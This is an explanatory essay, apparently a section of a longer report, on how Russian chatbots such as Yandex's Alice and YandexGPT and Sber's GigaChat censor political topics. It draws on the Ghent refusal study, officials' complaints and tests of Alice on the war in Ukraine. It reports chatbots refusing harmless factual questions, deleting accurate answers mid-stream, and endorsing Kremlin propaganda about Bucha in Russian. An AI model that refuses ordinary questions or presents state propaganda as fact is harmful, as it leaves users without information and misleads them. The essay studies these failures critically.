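Because nobody at Yandex reads an answer before it appears, managers might argue that they had not acted "knowingly", but that defence would weaken after the first complaint, when they could no longer say they were unaware of the problem. Russian criminal law applies to people, not companies, so the risk fell on individual employees. A prison sentence for a manager would be a serious matter for Yandex, unlike the 2019 fines for insulting the authorities, which were trivial for a company of its size.

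The law also gave developers a reason to lower a filter's threshold. In the earlier example, a missed prompt was 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the threshold was 0.05. If the law made a missed prompt 999 times as bad (an invented figure), the threshold would fall to 0.001, and the filter would refuse many more harmless questions, including some about geography.

### Officials complain about silence

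In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, complained about refusals by Yandex's chatbot. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, he asked it when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera stood. It replied, "I'm still just learning and I don't want to look stupid."

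Medvedev then asked for the straight-line distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukrainian forces often shelled. The chatbot gave 429 km, which is about right. When he repeated the question, it gave an evasive answer, though he said it measured other distances without a problem.

A filter that checked only the prompt would not explain the change, unless someone adjusted it in between. The filter may have checked the whole conversation, which by then included Bandera and the seized assets, or it may have checked the answer. The model may also have produced the refusal itself. Medvedev's account doesn't contain enough detail to determine which explanation is right.

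He called the chatbot a "terrible coward" and said its failures gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as "foreign agents", a restrictive legal status that Russia gives to critics of the state. A consortium of Russian investors had taken over the company's Russian business days earlier. The Bell read the threat as aimed at these investors and at managers who had stayed in Russia after the invasion.

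Later that month Valery Fadeyev, the head of the president's Human Rights Council, made a similar complaint at a forum on digital rights. Neither Alice nor Marusya, the assistant of the social media company VK, answered when he asked whom Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha. (Donbas is the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine, which Russia claims to have annexed.) Fadeyev had also put his questions to ChatGPT, expecting Western propaganda, but it gave both sides' opinions. He thought this answer was vague but better than none, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*.

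Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied at the forum that mistakes were tolerable on some topics, but that on others the company could face criminal prosecution, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now," he said, because a bad answer would most likely have got the product banned. This is the clearest reason anyone at Yandex has given for a refusal, but it concerns Alice in wartime and is only indirect evidence about Balaboba in 2021.

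Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected that children, and even teenagers, should get one answer rather than several points of view. He mocked the idea of telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it a fake. But Fadeyev had just described a similar answer from ChatGPT with some approval, so Yandex would have had trouble satisfying both men.

These officials were complaining about Alice's silence, so the state can't simply have wanted refusals. They would probably have liked Alice to repeat the official version, or at least say something. But the two outlets' reports of the forum don't mention any offer of an approved text or protection from prosecutors. Yandex censored itself because a wrong answer could lead to prison under the law, while silence had so far led only to public scolding.

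The dispute doesn't show what the government as a whole thought. Fadeyev's council is an advisory body, and neither he nor Medvedev decided which websites the regulator blocked. Officials who were content with the chatbot's refusals had no reason to speak publicly about them.

### The Ghent University study

The best measurements of how often Yandex's models refuse come from Ghent University. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They sent each model the request "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name, using 2,371 names and up to six languages. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

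The researchers use "hard censorship" for refusals and "soft censorship" for answers that leave out something important. They divide refusals into three kinds:

- **Error refusals:** the system returns an error message caused by a moderation rule.
- **Canned refusals:** the same text appears in response to many different names, which suggests that a separate filter replaced the model's answer.
- **Generated refusals:** the wording varies, which suggests that the model wrote the refusal itself, probably because of its training.

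To find generated refusals, a second language model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia page and classified the response as matching the page, describing someone else or declining to answer.

The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat (from the state-controlled bank Sber), refused far more often than the others:

| Model and language | All refusals | Canned | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
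| YandexGPT, Russian | 27.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| YandexGPT, Spanish | 26.1% | 21.2% | 4.9% |
| GigaChat, Russian | 33.5% | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| GigaChat, English | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

YandexGPT's refusal rates in its other two languages, one of them English, were 11.6% and 14.6%. *Censored AI*, by the activist site Respublica, also gives 27% for Russian but adds that YandexGPT refused far less often in foreign languages. The Spanish figure contradicts this. It also weakens Noels and colleagues' suggestion that YandexGPT's refusals may have been designed mainly for Russian readers. GigaChat fits that idea much better, since its Russian rate was more than four times its English one.

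Most of YandexGPT's refusals in Russian were generated, and some of these may have reflected a lack of information. The researchers found that the second model sometimes marked a response as a refusal when it only stated that the tested model had no information about the person. They tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, the smaller of two versions, and a small model will not have information about every diplomat. Its refusal rate was 30.5% for people born in Russia, 26.4% for people born in Africa and 13.4% for Americans. A Russian model should have more information about Russian politicians than African ones, so missing information can't explain the whole pattern.

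Canned refusals are harder to attribute to gaps in the model's knowledge. YandexGPT gave them for 23.4% of requests about people born in Russia and 10.5% of those about Americans. Noels and colleagues quote, in translation, one about Hunter Biden, the son of the American president at the time. YandexGPT responded that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page, so a user who wanted a short biography still had to search for one.

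To measure soft censorship, the researchers looked for a crime, or a contribution to fighting one, that at least 80% of the models mentioned, and then counted the models that left it out. For 47 people born in Russia, most models agreed on an accusation. In English, YandexGPT omitted such an accusation for only 2.1% of them, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o. YandexGPT's low rate may not reflect candour, because refusals don't count as omissions and it may already have refused to discuss the most politically sensitive people. Its answers were short, which tends to increase omissions for reasons unrelated to politics.

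The researchers say it is often impossible to tell whether such censorship is deliberate, and they use the word "censorship" without assuming intent. The models date from about late 2024, so the figures don't describe Alice AI. The figures also come from neutral requests for information about a person, which are an easier test than questions about the war.

### How Alice withdraws an answer

*Punished for a Prompt* (2026), from T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, describes three ways to stop a model from discussing a subject. Developers can remove the subject from the training data, but the model may then produce false information about it. They can fine-tune the model using people's ratings of its answers, though a persistent user might still get the information out. Or they can filter the output, a crude method but one that is quick to change. This is useful in Russia because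 the authorities keep adding to the lists of "foreign agents" and banned organizations, and retraining a large model after every addition would be far too expensive.

When asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel about a romance between two young men at a Soviet summer camp, Alice usually replies, "I won't answer that question, because I don't really know enough about it." But T-invariant found that if the user approached the book indirectly, Alice could begin a substantive answer before the filter intervened. The model evidently had information about the book, so Yandex had not removed it from the training data.

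Users can sometimes watch an answer disappear. A chatbot usually displays its answer while it is still writing, because people dislike waiting. A filter that checks the output may need several sentences before the text scores above its threshold, and by then those sentences are on the screen. The program can only delete them and show a canned refusal instead. The personal blog post *Large and sometimes Oppressive Language Models (LOLs)* quotes Alice's message: "There are subjects in which I might make mistakes. I'd better keep quiet." Yandex could avoid these visible deletions by holding back each answer until the check is complete, but Alice would then seem slower.

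Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the Ukrainian project Policy Genome, recorded one such case when he asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice correctly answered that Russian forces were responsible, then replaced the answer with a refusal seconds later. For a study published in January 2026, he asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian claims on the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. *I tested Russia's AI* reports that Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers.

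The 86% figure represents six of seven questions, a small sample, and Samokhodskyi chose questions on which he expected propaganda. Even so, the contrast between languages is too large to dismiss. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that, in Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused or gave the pro-Kremlin version. None of the four Western chatbots endorsed the propaganda, although they sometimes treated established facts as matters of opinion.

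The Russian answers differ from those Fadeyev got in 2024. Alice wouldn't tell him what had happened in Bucha, but in Samokhodskyi's test it said in Russian that the massacre was staged. This is close to the single answer that Ashmanov had demanded. Yandex may have given in to the officials, or its new owners may have been more willing to follow the official line. A newer model might also have learned that line without any intervention, from several more years of wartime Russian news. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that Yandex's assistant went from refusing some questions about the war to answering them with propaganda.

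An informal test of GigaChat 3 suggests that refusals can depend heavily on the service around a model. The test, described in *iva's Shortform*, used the downloadable weights, which bypassed Sber's website and its filters. GigaChat refused three of 21 politically sensitive questions in Russian and showed a pro-Russian bias in its answers to three more. The older version tested by the Ghent researchers had refused a third of much milder requests in Russian, almost always with canned text. The comparison is loose because the questions and model versions differ, but a filter outside the model would produce this pattern.

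Russians can also seek answers from foreign chatbots. They reportedly prefer these to YandexGPT and GigaChat, though they usually need a VPN to reach them, according to Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025).

### The AI law of 2026

Russia had no general law on AI models when Krainov defended Alice's silence. An early draft of one, which T-invariant analysed in 2026, dealt directly with his problem. It made developers liable for illegal output if they knew or should have known that their model could produce it, but exempted those who had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to refuse too much. The draft also banned users from getting around a model's built-in restrictions.

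The government then cut the bill heavily. By June 2026 it had 13 articles and covered only models with more than a billion parameters, ServerNews (2026) reported. Even Balaboba's small model would have exceeded that threshold. The liability rules in the early draft may therefore differ from those in the final law. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in July, completing all three readings in two days, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site. Most of it was due to take effect on 1 September 2026 and the rest on 1 March 2027.

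The law provides for state support of "sovereign" and "national" models, partly to preserve "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as the Moskva news agency (2026) reported from the first reading. On 27 November the digital ministry published draft rules for public comment. According to CNews, sovereign models must be entirely Russian, while national ones may build on foreign open models if a Russian company creates them and trains them in Russia.

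Yandex has an interest in both categories. It began training the main Alice AI language model from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open model, which would seem to rule out sovereign status. In September 2026 it released the weights of an 80-billion-parameter model under the same permissive licence as YaLM 100B, and presented the model as sovereign. Support tied to values could give Yandex a reason to train a model to give approved answers, whereas the 2022 law had mainly given it a reason to have the model refuse to answer.
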